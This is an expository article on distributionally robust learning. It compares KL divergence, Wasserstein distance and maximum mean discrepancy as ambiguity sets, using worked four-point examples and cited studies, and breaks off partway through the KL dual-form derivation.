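# KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy as ambiguity measures for distributionally robust learning

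## The learning problem and the three distances

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a model, or any other decision, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. The modeler specifies a set of plausible distributions and picks the model whose expected loss is lowest under the least favorable one. In machine learning, this set is usually a ball around the training data, and the modeler must choose the distance that defines it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of smooth functions under the two distributions. These distances produce different balls around the same training data, so a model trained against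 one ball may not be protected against a shift that another would have covered.

### Ordinary training and where it fails

Ordinary training starts from data points $z_1,\dots,z_n$, a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell(\theta,z)$, a number that is high when the model does badly on the point $z$. It picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i).$$

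Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization (ERM). The average training loss is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which gives each of the $n$ training points weight $1/n$. ERM therefore optimizes for $\hat P$, while the user cares about performance on new data.

Chance alone can make a model's average loss on the sample differ from its true expected loss. Suppose a hundred candidate models all have a true expected loss of 1, and the sample average of each is off by an independent random error of about 0.1. The lowest sample average will be near 0.75, because minimization selects the model with the most negative error, but that model's expected loss on fresh data is still 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, observe that a decision tuned to one dataset often performs poorly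 on a second, even when both come from the same distribution. Researchers in several fields have encountered this effect separately. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the optimizer's curse, error maximization and optimization bias among its names, along with overfitting, the term used in machine learning.

The other failure occurs when a model is applied to data from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a hospital trains a model on scans from one machine and then buys another machine, or a lender fits a model to last year's applicants and applies it to this year's. More training data from the same source reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to the change in distribution.

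### The robust problem

DRO replaces the single distribution $\hat P$ with a set of them. Write $D$ for a distance between distributions and $\varepsilon\ge 0$ for a number that the modeler chooses. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

For a fixed model, the inner maximization finds the highest expected loss over every distribution $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat P$, which is the model's worst-case risk. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since some problems approach their worst case without reaching it.) The outer minimization then picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. The set of permitted $Q$ is called the ambiguity set, $\varepsilon$ is its radius, and the distribution at its center, here $\hat P$, is the nominal distribution.

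With a radius of zero, the set contains only $\hat P$ (as long as the distance is zero for no other distribution), and the problem is ERM again. If the set instead contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimization, which uses no probabilities. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore place DRO between robust optimization and classical stochastic optimization, which assumes a single distribution is correct.

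If the true distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, an event known as coverage, the worst-case risk is a computable upper bound on the unknown expected loss under that distribution. A larger set makes coverage more likely, but a set that also admits pathological distributions makes the model too conservative. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want a set that is rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence but small enough to exclude pathological ones. They also want the set to be easy to build from data and the resulting problem to be solvable with standard software. No distance is best on all four criteria.

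The idea is older than machine learning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied the newsvendor, a seller who must choose an order quantity before seeing the demand, and looked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit over all demand distributions with a known mean and variance. For decades most ambiguity sets followed Scarf in fixing a few moments (averages of powers of the data), and a 2010 paper of this kind by Delage and Ye gave the field its present name. Kuhn and colleagues point out that distributions with very different shapes can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. By contrast, the radius of a ball around the data can shrink as data accumulate. Ben-Tal and colleagues built such balls in 2013 from the φ-divergences, the family to which KL belongs. Pflug and Wozabal had already used Wasserstein balls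 for portfolio selection in 2007, but the general methods for solving such problems relied on global optimization, which required heavy computation and did not guarantee finding the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2018, showed that for many losses the problem reduces to a finite convex program. In 2019 Staib and Jegelka introduced the MMD ball in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*.

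### Four data points, and what a dual form is

The three distances can be compared numerically on a dataset of four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the real line, each with weight 1/4. The loss at any position equals the position, which can be read as the size of a model's error. The model is fixed, so only the inner maximization remains. The average loss is 1.5, which is also the worst-case risk at radius zero. If the ambiguity set contained every distribution on the four points, the worst-case risk would be 3.

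Calculating that last figure gives a small example of a dual form, the device that makes DRO computable. The direct method is to search over all ways of spreading weight across the four points. The dual method is to search over a single number $t$ that is at least as large as each of the four losses. No weighted average of the losses can exceed such a $t$, so $t$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The smallest such $t$ is 3, and the distribution with all its weight on the last point attains it.

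A limit on distance brings in a second number, a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of distance. Consider

$$\max_Q\ \Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\lambda\big(D(Q,\hat P)-\varepsilon\big)\Big\},$$

where $Q$ is now free to leave the ball. Inside the ball $D(Q,\hat P)-\varepsilon$ is zero or negative, so the extra term can only add to the expected loss, and the whole expression is at least the worst-case risk whatever the price. Minimizing over $\lambda$ gives the tightest bound of this type. Balls in all three distances are convex, meaning that a mixture of two members is again a member, and under mild further conditions the tightest bound equals the worst-case risk exactly. Progress then depends on solving the remaining maximization over $Q$ by hand, and the three distances differ a good deal in how easily it yields.

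### KL divergence

KL divergence is an expected log ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],\qquad\text{or, for discrete data,}\qquad \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $dQ/dP$ is the probability (or density) of an outcome under $Q$ divided by its probability (or density) under $P$. KL is zero when this ratio is 1 everywhere, grows as the two distributions diverge, and is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to outcomes that have probability zero under $P$. Other φ-divergences apply a different function to the same ratio. Chi-square, for instance, averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1.

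Tilting the weights of the four points toward the high losses, to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, raises the average loss from 1.5 to 2. For the tilted distribution $Q$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$ is 0.106 and $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.122. The two values are close here, but the two orders define different ambiguity sets. The KL ball contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$. The other order gives what Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. For discrete data, the probability of the observed sample under $Q$, divided by its probability under $\hat P$, equals $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|Q)}$. For the tilted weights this is $e^{-4\times 0.122}$, or about 0.61, so the four observations are 61 percent as likely under the tilted distribution as under the empirical one. A likelihood set therefore contains every distribution under which the data remain reasonably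 probable.

The formula does not use the points' positions, so both KL values would stay the same if the fourth point lay at 300 instead of 3. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) states more generally that a φ-divergence does not change under any one-to-one relabeling of the outcomes, given a technical condition on the map. This is convenient when the data have no natural geometry, but it loses information when they do.

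### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance starts from the geometry. Picture the two distributions as piles of sand of equal total mass, and ask for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. A transport plan, or coupling, lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a pair $(x,y)$ in which $x$ alone follows $P$ and $y$ alone follows $Q$. With a distance $d$ between data points and an exponent $p\ge 1$,

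$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[d(x,y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The transport cost of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $y$ is $d(x,y)^p$. The modeler chooses $d$, and for images or text that choice is far from obvious.

Peyré proves that, for every $p\ge1$, the best plan on a line keeps the mass in order, moving the lowest part of one distribution to the lowest part of the other, and so on up. To reach the tilted weights, the plan moves 0.15 of the mass from 0 to 1, 0.2 from 1 to 2, and 0.15 from 2 to 3. Half the mass travels one unit, so $W_1=0.5$ and $W_2=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

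Suppose instead that all four points move right by 0.5 and keep their weights. The average loss is again 2. $W_1$ is 0.5 as before, but $W_2$ is now only 0.5, because $W_2$ squares the distances and so gives disproportionate weight to long moves, and here no mass moves far.

For $p=1$ there is a second formula, known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \big(\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_P[f]\big).$$

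A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. We can check the two formulas against each other on the four points. The plan above moves mass an average distance of 0.5, so $W_1$ is at most 0.5. The function $f(z)=z$ is 1-Lipschitz and its average rises by 0.5, so $W_1$ is at least 0.5.

### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

MMD has the same form as this second formula but uses a different class of test functions, which comes from a kernel. A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two data points. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls toward 0 as they separate. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. With $\sigma=1$, for example, $k(0,1)\approx 0.61$ and $k(0,3)\approx 0.01$. A kernel must also make the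 double sum $\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$ zero or positive for all choices of points $x_i$ and weights $r_i$, including negative weights, because this sum will serve as a squared length.

When the first argument of the kernel is fixed at $x$, $k(x,\cdot)$ is a function of the second. For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bell-shaped bump with its peak at $x$. Weighted sums of such functions, $f=\sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,\cdot)$, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, written $\mathcal H$. The squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of $f$ with $k(x,\cdot)$ is the value $f(x)$, a property that most of the theory relies on.

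The RKHS norm measures how rough a function is. With $\sigma=1$, the smallest norm of any function that equals −1 at one point and +1 at another is 1.4 when the points are 3 apart, 2.3 when they are 1 apart, and 20 when they are 0.1 apart. Functions in the unit ball of the RKHS, which have norm at most 1, therefore cannot change quickly.

A distribution enters this space through its mean embedding, $\mu_P=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$, which is the average of the bumps at its data points. For the four-point dataset it is the average of four bells, a single smooth curve. MMD is the distance between two such curves, and also the largest gap in expectation that a function in the unit ball can show:

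$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_{\mathcal H}=\max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le1}\big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big).$$

The two expressions agree because, by the reproducing property, $\mathbb E_P[f]$ is the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_P$. The gap $\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]$ is therefore the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_P-\mu_Q$. Among functions of norm 1, this is largest when $f$ points in the direction of $\mu_P-\mu_Q$, and the maximum is the norm of $\mu_P-\mu_Q$.

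Expanding the square lets us compute MMD from three averages of the kernel, without the curves or the maximization. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the mean similarity within $P$, plus the mean similarity within $Q$, minus twice the mean similarity between them. The distances between the training data and each of the two altered versions of the four-point dataset are as follows.

| | Tilted weights | Points slid by 0.5 |
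|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Weights | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 each |
| Average loss | 2 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$ | 0.106 | infinite |
| $W_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $W_2$ | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| MMD (Gaussian, $\sigma=1$) | 0.246 | 0.183 |

Both changes hurt the model's performance equally. Under KL, the tilt is close to the data and the slide is infinitely far away. Under MMD and $W_2$, the slide is closer to the data than the tilt is, and under $W_1$ the two are equally far from it.

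Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. KL is dimensionless and unbounded, Wasserstein distance has the units of $d$, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most $\sqrt2$. Recording the positions in centimeters instead of meters does not change KL, but it multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 100 and changes MMD unless the bandwidth is rescaled too. A radius of 0.2 therefore does not imply the same degree of caution under each distance.

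### Which of the three are metrics

A distance in the strict sense, called a metric, is zero only between identical distributions, has the same value in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. This inequality means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

KL meets the first requirement but fails symmetry and the triangle inequality. The tilted weights already showed that it is asymmetric. To see that the triangle inequality fails, take three coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The divergence of the first from the third is 0.51, but the divergences of the first from the second and the second from the third add up to only 0.24.

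Wasserstein distance is a metric if $d$ is a metric and the distributions have finite $p$-th moments. The hard part of the proof is the triangle inequality, which Peyré proves by gluing. A plan from $P$ to $R$ and a plan from $R$ to $Q$ share the marginal $R$, so one can chain them into a plan from $P$ to $Q$ whose transport cost is bounded in terms of theirs.

The triangle inequality is useful in DRO because it lets us bound sampling error and distribution shift separately, then add the bounds. If the empirical distribution of the training data is within $a$ of the distribution that generated it, and the deployment distribution is within $b$ of that same distribution, then a ball of radius $a+b$ around the empirical distribution contains the deployment distribution. This argument does not work for KL, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

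MMD is the length of the difference between two mean embeddings, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It can fail the first requirement, because for some kernels different distributions are at distance zero. With the kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the mean embedding of a distribution on the line depends only on its mean, and MMD is the absolute difference between the two means. A distribution with all its mass at 1.5 is then at distance zero from the four-point dataset, and the tilted and slid versions are at distance zero from each other. Even a ball of radius zero around the dataset contains every distribution with mean 1.5. This ball is a moment set of the older kind, and no amount of data would shrink it to a single distribution. A kernel is called characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings, and MMD is a metric exactly when the kernel is characteristic.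 Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are characteristic.

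## Which distributions each set contains

The first step in choosing a distance is to identify the shift the model may face and check that the ambiguity set contains it. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) tests a robust solution whose ambiguity set is an MMD ball of radius 0.5, using test data moved away from the training data in steps. When the perturbation reached about 1.5, the estimated MMD between training and test data passed 0.5, and at about the same point the loss began to exceed the upper bound that holds for distributions inside the ball.

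Anyone with a sample of the shifted data can run this check for MMD or Wasserstein distance. It does not work for KL, which is infinite between two samples that have no points in common.

### A KL ball only reweights the training points

A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if $Q$ gives probability zero to every event to which $P$ does. As noted earlier, KL is infinite when this condition fails. For the empirical distribution, the proof takes a few lines if we start from a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues derive:

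$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[f]-\log \mathbb E_P\big[e^{f}\big]\Big\},$$

where $f$ ranges over all bounded functions. Let $A$ be the set of all outcomes other than the training points, and suppose that $Q$ gives $A$ some probability $\delta>0$. Choose an $f$ that equals a constant $c$ on $A$ and 0 on the training points. Then $\mathbb E_Q[f]=c\,\delta$. The second term is $\log 1=0$, because $\hat P$ gives $A$ no probability. So $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\ge c\,\delta$ for every $c$, however large, and the divergence is infinite.

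Every member of a KL ball around $\hat P$ therefore sits on the training points and differs from $\hat P$ only in its weights. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points, so $\delta=1$ and no finite radius is large enough to include it. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, if the data come from a continuous distribution, the KL ball contains that distribution with probability zero. (The reason they give is that every member must put positive weight on every training point. That is true of the reversed divergence, below. A member of the KL ball can drop training points.)

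On the four-point dataset, dropping the point at 0 and sharing its weight equally among the others gives a KL divergence of $\log(4/3)$, or 0.288. Putting all the weight on the point at 3 gives $\log 4$, or 1.386. A ball of radius $\log 4$ contains every distribution on the four points, and a larger ball contains no others, so the worst-case risk can never exceed 3, the largest loss in the training data.

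### The likelihood ball

The likelihood ball reverses the arguments of KL and contains all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le r$. $Q$ must give every training point some weight, since the log ratio at a point becomes infinite if $Q$ gives it none. But $Q$ may also put probability on outcomes that are not in the training data.

How much? Suppose $Q$ puts a total of $\epsilon$ on unseen outcomes and leaves $1-\epsilon$ for the $n$ training points. By Jensen's inequality, the divergence is smallest when the training points share that remainder equally, and then

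$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1n\log\frac{1/n}{(1-\epsilon)/n}=-\log(1-\epsilon).$$

This is at most $r$ exactly when $\epsilon\le 1-e^{-r}$. With $r=0.1$, up to 9.5 percent of the probability can go to unseen outcomes.

A KL ball around the empirical distribution contains only distributions on the training points, as does a chi-square ball with the divergence in its usual order. Staib and Jegelka say the same of any φ-divergence ball, which is too broad. A φ-divergence averages a convex function $\phi$ of the probability ratio, and Kuhn and colleagues show that mass on unseen outcomes makes it infinite if $\phi(s)/s$ grows without limit as $s$ increases. This happens for KL, where $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$. For the likelihood divergence, $\phi(s)=-\log s+s-1$, so $\phi(s)/s$ levels off at 1 and the ball can include distributions with mass on unseen outcomes. Total variation,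 which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, also permits unseen outcomes. Much of the literature nevertheless follows Ben-Tal and colleagues in adding absolute continuity as a separate constraint, so whether unseen outcomes are allowed can depend on which version a paper uses.

A ball can allow some unseen outcomes and still exclude every continuous distribution. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a φ-divergence ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P$ contains a continuous distribution only if it contains all distributions. In total variation, for example, every continuous distribution is at distance 1 from $\hat P$, the largest possible value, so a ball large enough to include one includes every distribution. A member of the likelihood ball can have a continuous part, but it must also keep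 positive weight on each training point.

The formula $1-e^{-r}$ also does not depend on where the unseen outcomes lie. Moving 9.5 percent of the mass in the four-point dataset to position 100 gives an expected loss of about 10.9, while moving it to position 1,000 gives about 96.5 with the same divergence. The worst-case risk therefore depends mostly on the largest outcome the modeler treats as possible.

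Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, found this effect in the newsvendor problem. They let demand range from 0 to 100, with equal costs for an unsold unit and a missed sale, and drew 50 or 500 observations from a binomial distribution centered at 50. They chose each radius so that the set contained the true distribution with more than 95 percent probability. The worst-case distribution in the likelihood ball had a large spike at a demand of 100, which has a true probability of $2^{-100}$. The spike was larger with 50 observations than with 500. The worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein ball had smooth tails and two modes, one at low demand and one at high demand.

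The likelihood ball does have a strong statistical argument in its favor. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) shows that the worst-case risk over this set is the least conservative prediction of expected cost from data whose chance of being too low falls at a required exponential rate as the sample grows. The paper stresses that the set is not a confidence region for the true distribution. So a set can support a guarantee without being a confidence region, though the guarantee then concerns sampling error and not a shift to new outcomes.

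### Wasserstein and MMD balls contain new outcomes

Spreading each of the four points evenly over an interval reaching 0.1 to either side gives a continuous distribution. The mass moves by 0.05 on average, so the Wasserstein distance from the original four points is $W_1=0.05$. Narrower intervals bring the distance as close to zero as we like, so every Wasserstein ball of positive radius contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones.

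The same example works for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, because this MMD is never more than $W_1/\sigma$. To see why, take any transport plan $\pi$ from $P$ to $Q$. The difference between the two mean embeddings is the average of $k(x,\cdot)-k(y,\cdot)$ over the pairs in the plan, and the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\ \le\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E_\pi\,\|x-y\|}{\sigma}.$$

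The second step uses $1-e^{-u}\le u$. Choosing the optimal transport plan for $W_1$ then gives the result. An MMD ball of radius $\varepsilon$ thus contains the entire $W_1$ ball of radius $\sigma\varepsilon$ around the same center. It also contains distributions very far from that center in $W_1$, as the next example shows.

The worst distribution in a set can be discrete even when the set contains continuous ones. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a Wasserstein ball around $n$ data points has a worst-case distribution, it has one supported on at most $n+1$ points. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) argues that this can make decisions too conservative if the modeler knows that the true distribution is continuous. The paper instead proposes the Sinkhorn discrepancy, a regularized transport cost that involves a reference distribution that the modeler chooses.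 If the reference distribution is normal, every distribution in the set is continuous, including the worst one.

### Three shifts of the four-point dataset

The table gives the distance from the four-point dataset to three altered versions of it. The MMD again uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.

| Shift | Average loss | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$ | $W_1$ | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2 | 0.106 | 0.5 | 0.246 |
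| Move the point at 3 to 3.1 | 1.525 | infinite | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Move the point at 3 to 100 | 25.75 | infinite | 24.25 | 0.354 |

A moderate change in the proportions gives a small KL divergence, but moving a point does not, however short the distance. Moving the point at 3 even to 3.001 makes the divergence infinite, so a new instrument that reads a thousandth too high produces data outside every KL ball. Guo, Hong and Yang (2017), in *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein*, observe that the divergence does not shrink even as the displacement shrinks to zero. The likelihood ball does not account for distance either. If half the weight of the point at 3 moves elsewhere, the reversed divergence is 0.173 whether the destination is 3.1 or 100.

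Under $W_1$, the reweighting is 20 times as large as the move to 3.1, and the move to 100 is 970 times as large as the move to 3.1. A ball of radius 0.5 includes the reweighting and the move to 3.1 but excludes the move to 100. It still contains distributions in which up to about half a percent of the total mass moves from 3 to 100.

MMD behaves like $W_1$ for short moves and then levels off. Moving a point of weight 1/4 over a distance $t$ gives an MMD of $\frac14\sqrt{2-2e^{-t^2/2}}$, which stays below 0.354. A move from 3 to 6 already gives 0.352, so at this bandwidth moving a point three units gives almost the same MMD as moving it 97. The third shift is only 1.4 times as large as the reweighting in MMD, although it raises the average loss to 25.75, compared with 2 for the reweighting. The leveling off is reassuring if distant points are likely to be recording errors, but it is a problem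 if the loss keeps growing with distance.

### A faded image and unseen failures

Gao and Kleywegt use three versions of an image to show what goes wrong when an ambiguity measure ignores geometry, a kind of problem that researchers in image retrieval had already noticed. A camera that loses contrast records a faded version of the true picture, with its dark pixels too light and its light pixels too dark. The nominal distribution is the histogram of gray levels in the faded picture, on a scale from 0 to 255. The ambiguity set should include the histogram of the true picture but exclude that of a third picture, which is too dark to show much detail.

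The KL divergence from the faded histogram is 5.05 for the true picture and only 2.33 for the dark one. Any KL ball that includes the true picture therefore includes the dark one, and a radius between the two values includes only the dark one. The $W_1$ distances are 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true picture and leave out the dark one. KL ranks the dark picture closer because it ignores how far apart the gray levels are. The example favors Wasserstein distance by design, since a loss of contrast moves mass over short distances and gray levels have a natural order.

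The second common argument against KL concerns rare events that are missing from the data. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) studies networks whose nodes or links can fail. A network with $n$ nodes that can fail has $2^n$ possible states, and the historical record usually includes few of them. In a small example, a planner installs capacity on the links of a network in which three intermediate nodes fail independently. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. Planning for the average of the sample needs at least 1,000 observations to come within 5 percent of the optimal cost.

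Suppose the sample contains no failures. The empirical distribution then assigns probability 1 to the state in which every node works. A KL ball of any radius around it contains only that distribution, so the robust plan is the same as the plan based on the sample average. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001, with distance equal to the number of nodes whose state differs, also includes distributions in which a single node fails with probability 0.001. Since a shortfall costs 1,000 per unit, this probability can add 1 per unit of shortfall to the expected cost. In the experiment, plans made with this radius strongly outperformed those based on the sample average and varied less from one dataset to another.

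But the result depends on the transport cost as much as on the kind of ball, because the set must also distinguish between unseen events. Subramanyam and colleagues repeated the comparison with a distance of 1 between any two different states, which turns the Wasserstein distance into total variation. The robust plan did no better than the sample average at any radius, and sometimes did worse. Under this distance, the worst-case distribution can add weight only to observed states and to the single worst state, in which the whole network fails.

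When the data do include a rare event, KL divergence can work better than Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much mass moves and how far but doesn't directly limit how many times more likely an event can become. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power system in which demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 in normal conditions and 4 in an extreme event with probability 1 percent. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15, the worst-case distribution moves 7.5 percent of the mass from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of the extreme event to 8.5 percent. The recommended extra capacity then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the most that the model allows.

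When Shen and colleagues add a KL term to the distance, the worst-case probability of the extreme event falls to 4.79 percent. Part of this reduction depends on how they set the two radii, because a plain KL ball of radius 0.12 would also contain the 8.5 percent distribution. They prove in a lemma that the KL term also makes every distribution in the set absolutely continuous with respect to the data, so the planner is again protected only against scenarios on record.

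### The case for KL

Some shifts really are changes in weight. A model may perform well on average and badly for a minority of its users, and then meet a population in which that minority is larger. For this kind of subpopulation shift, the KL ball gives a simple guarantee. Take any group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the data within that group. Each member's weight rises by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the log ratio is the same throughout the group and

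$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\log(1/\alpha).$$

A KL ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, including groups that nobody has defined. For groups of 10 percent the radius is 2.3, but doubling the share of such a group to 20 percent needs a radius of only 0.044. The corresponding Wasserstein radius would depend on how far apart the groups lie in the data space, and a larger radius would also allow more movement of individual points.

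A reweighted training sample can stand in for a new population if it includes enough people like those in that population. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) describes a state government that must decide who should join an employment program, using a trial from another state. If the two states differ only in the mix of ages, past earnings and other recorded characteristics, the government can reweight the trial data by the ratio of the two densities, provided that ratio is known. Reweighting fails if people with the same characteristics respond differently in the second state, because their outcomes may lie outside the range recorded in the trial. Kido therefore keeps absolute continuity for the characteristics but uses a $W_1$ ball for the outcomes. On data from welfare-to-work experiments in the early 1980s, the resulting rule did better in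 the target population than a rule that assumed identical responses.

A KL ball around the training points contains only reweightings of those points, so KL is a reasonable choice when the shift changes only the proportions of familiar cases. If the shift introduces new cases, the ball excludes it at every radius.

One remedy is to change the center of the ball. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, warn that restricting the set to the training points could hurt generalization, and describe work that uses a kernel density estimate as the nominal distribution. This method replaces each data point with a small bell-shaped density and averages these densities. The kernel here is a probability density and has a different role from the kernel in MMD. The nominal distribution is then continuous, so a KL ball around it contains other continuous distributions.

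Smoothing also gives KL some sensitivity to distance. If we replace each of the four points with a normal density of standard deviation $h=0.5$, moving the density centered at 3 to 3.1 gives a KL divergence of at most $\frac14\cdot\frac{0.1^2}{2h^2}=0.005$, while moving it to 100 gives about 4,700. Without smoothing, both divergences are infinite. The smoothed values depend on $h$, which the modeler has to choose. Halving $h$ multiplies the bound for the small move by four.

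Smoothing introduces a modeling error at the center of the set. If the loss is the square of the position, its average is 3.5 over the four points but 3.75 under the smoothed distribution, and this difference remains even at radius zero. The error can be much larger with many variables, because density estimates then need far more data. The new ball also excludes every discrete distribution, including the empirical one, because a continuous nominal distribution gives each single point probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Liu and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the divergence instead of the data. They combine KL with Wasserstein distance, or with the related Lévy–Prokhorov distance, and keep the empirical distribution as the center.

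## Training against a KL ball

Finding a model's worst-case risk over a KL ball around the empirical distribution means searching over $n$ weights, one for each training point. The dual form replaces that search with a search over one number, which is the main reason training against a KL ball takes little more computation than ordinary training.

### The dual form

Write $r$ for the radius and $\ell_i$ for the model's loss on training point $i$. As before, we set a price $\lambda>0$ on divergence and let the weights $q$ leave the ball. For a given price, the task is to maximize

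$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\lambda\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)-r\Big).$$

Define the weights $q^*_i=e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big/\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms gives $\ell_i=\lambda\log q^*_i+\lambda\log\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}$, and substituting this for $\ell_i$ turns the expression into

$$\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}\Big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is never positive, and it is zero when $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the maximizer. Minimizing over the price then gives the dual form:

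$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu and Hong prove the same equality for continuous nominal distributions, under a condition on the loss discussed below. In finance, the right-hand side is called the entropic value at risk.

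The worst distribution $q^*$ thus weights each training point in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $\lambda$ is $r-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\hat P)$, so at the minimum $q^*$ lies on the boundary of the ball. The weights are too even if $\lambda$ is above its minimizing value and too concentrated if it is below.

The one exception is a ball large enough to contain the distribution with all its weight on the highest loss, for which the minimum lies at the limit $\lambda\to0$. Hu and Hong show that this happens exactly when $r\ge\log(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the nominal probability of the highest loss. For the four-point dataset $\kappa=1/4$, which gives the radius of $\log 4$ found earlier.

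### The four points, and the link to variance

At $r=0.1$, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the four-point dataset is $\lambda\approx2.41$. The weights on the points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then about 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42, and the worst-case risk is 1.99, compared with an average loss of 1.5.

We can check this figure by hand. When the radius is small, $\lambda$ is large, and the logarithm is approximately $m/\lambda+V/(2\lambda^2)$, where $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the losses under $\hat P$. The quantity to minimize becomes $m+\lambda r+V/(2\lambda)$. Its minimum is at $\lambda=\sqrt{V/(2r)}$, and the value there is

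$$m+\sqrt{2rV}.$$

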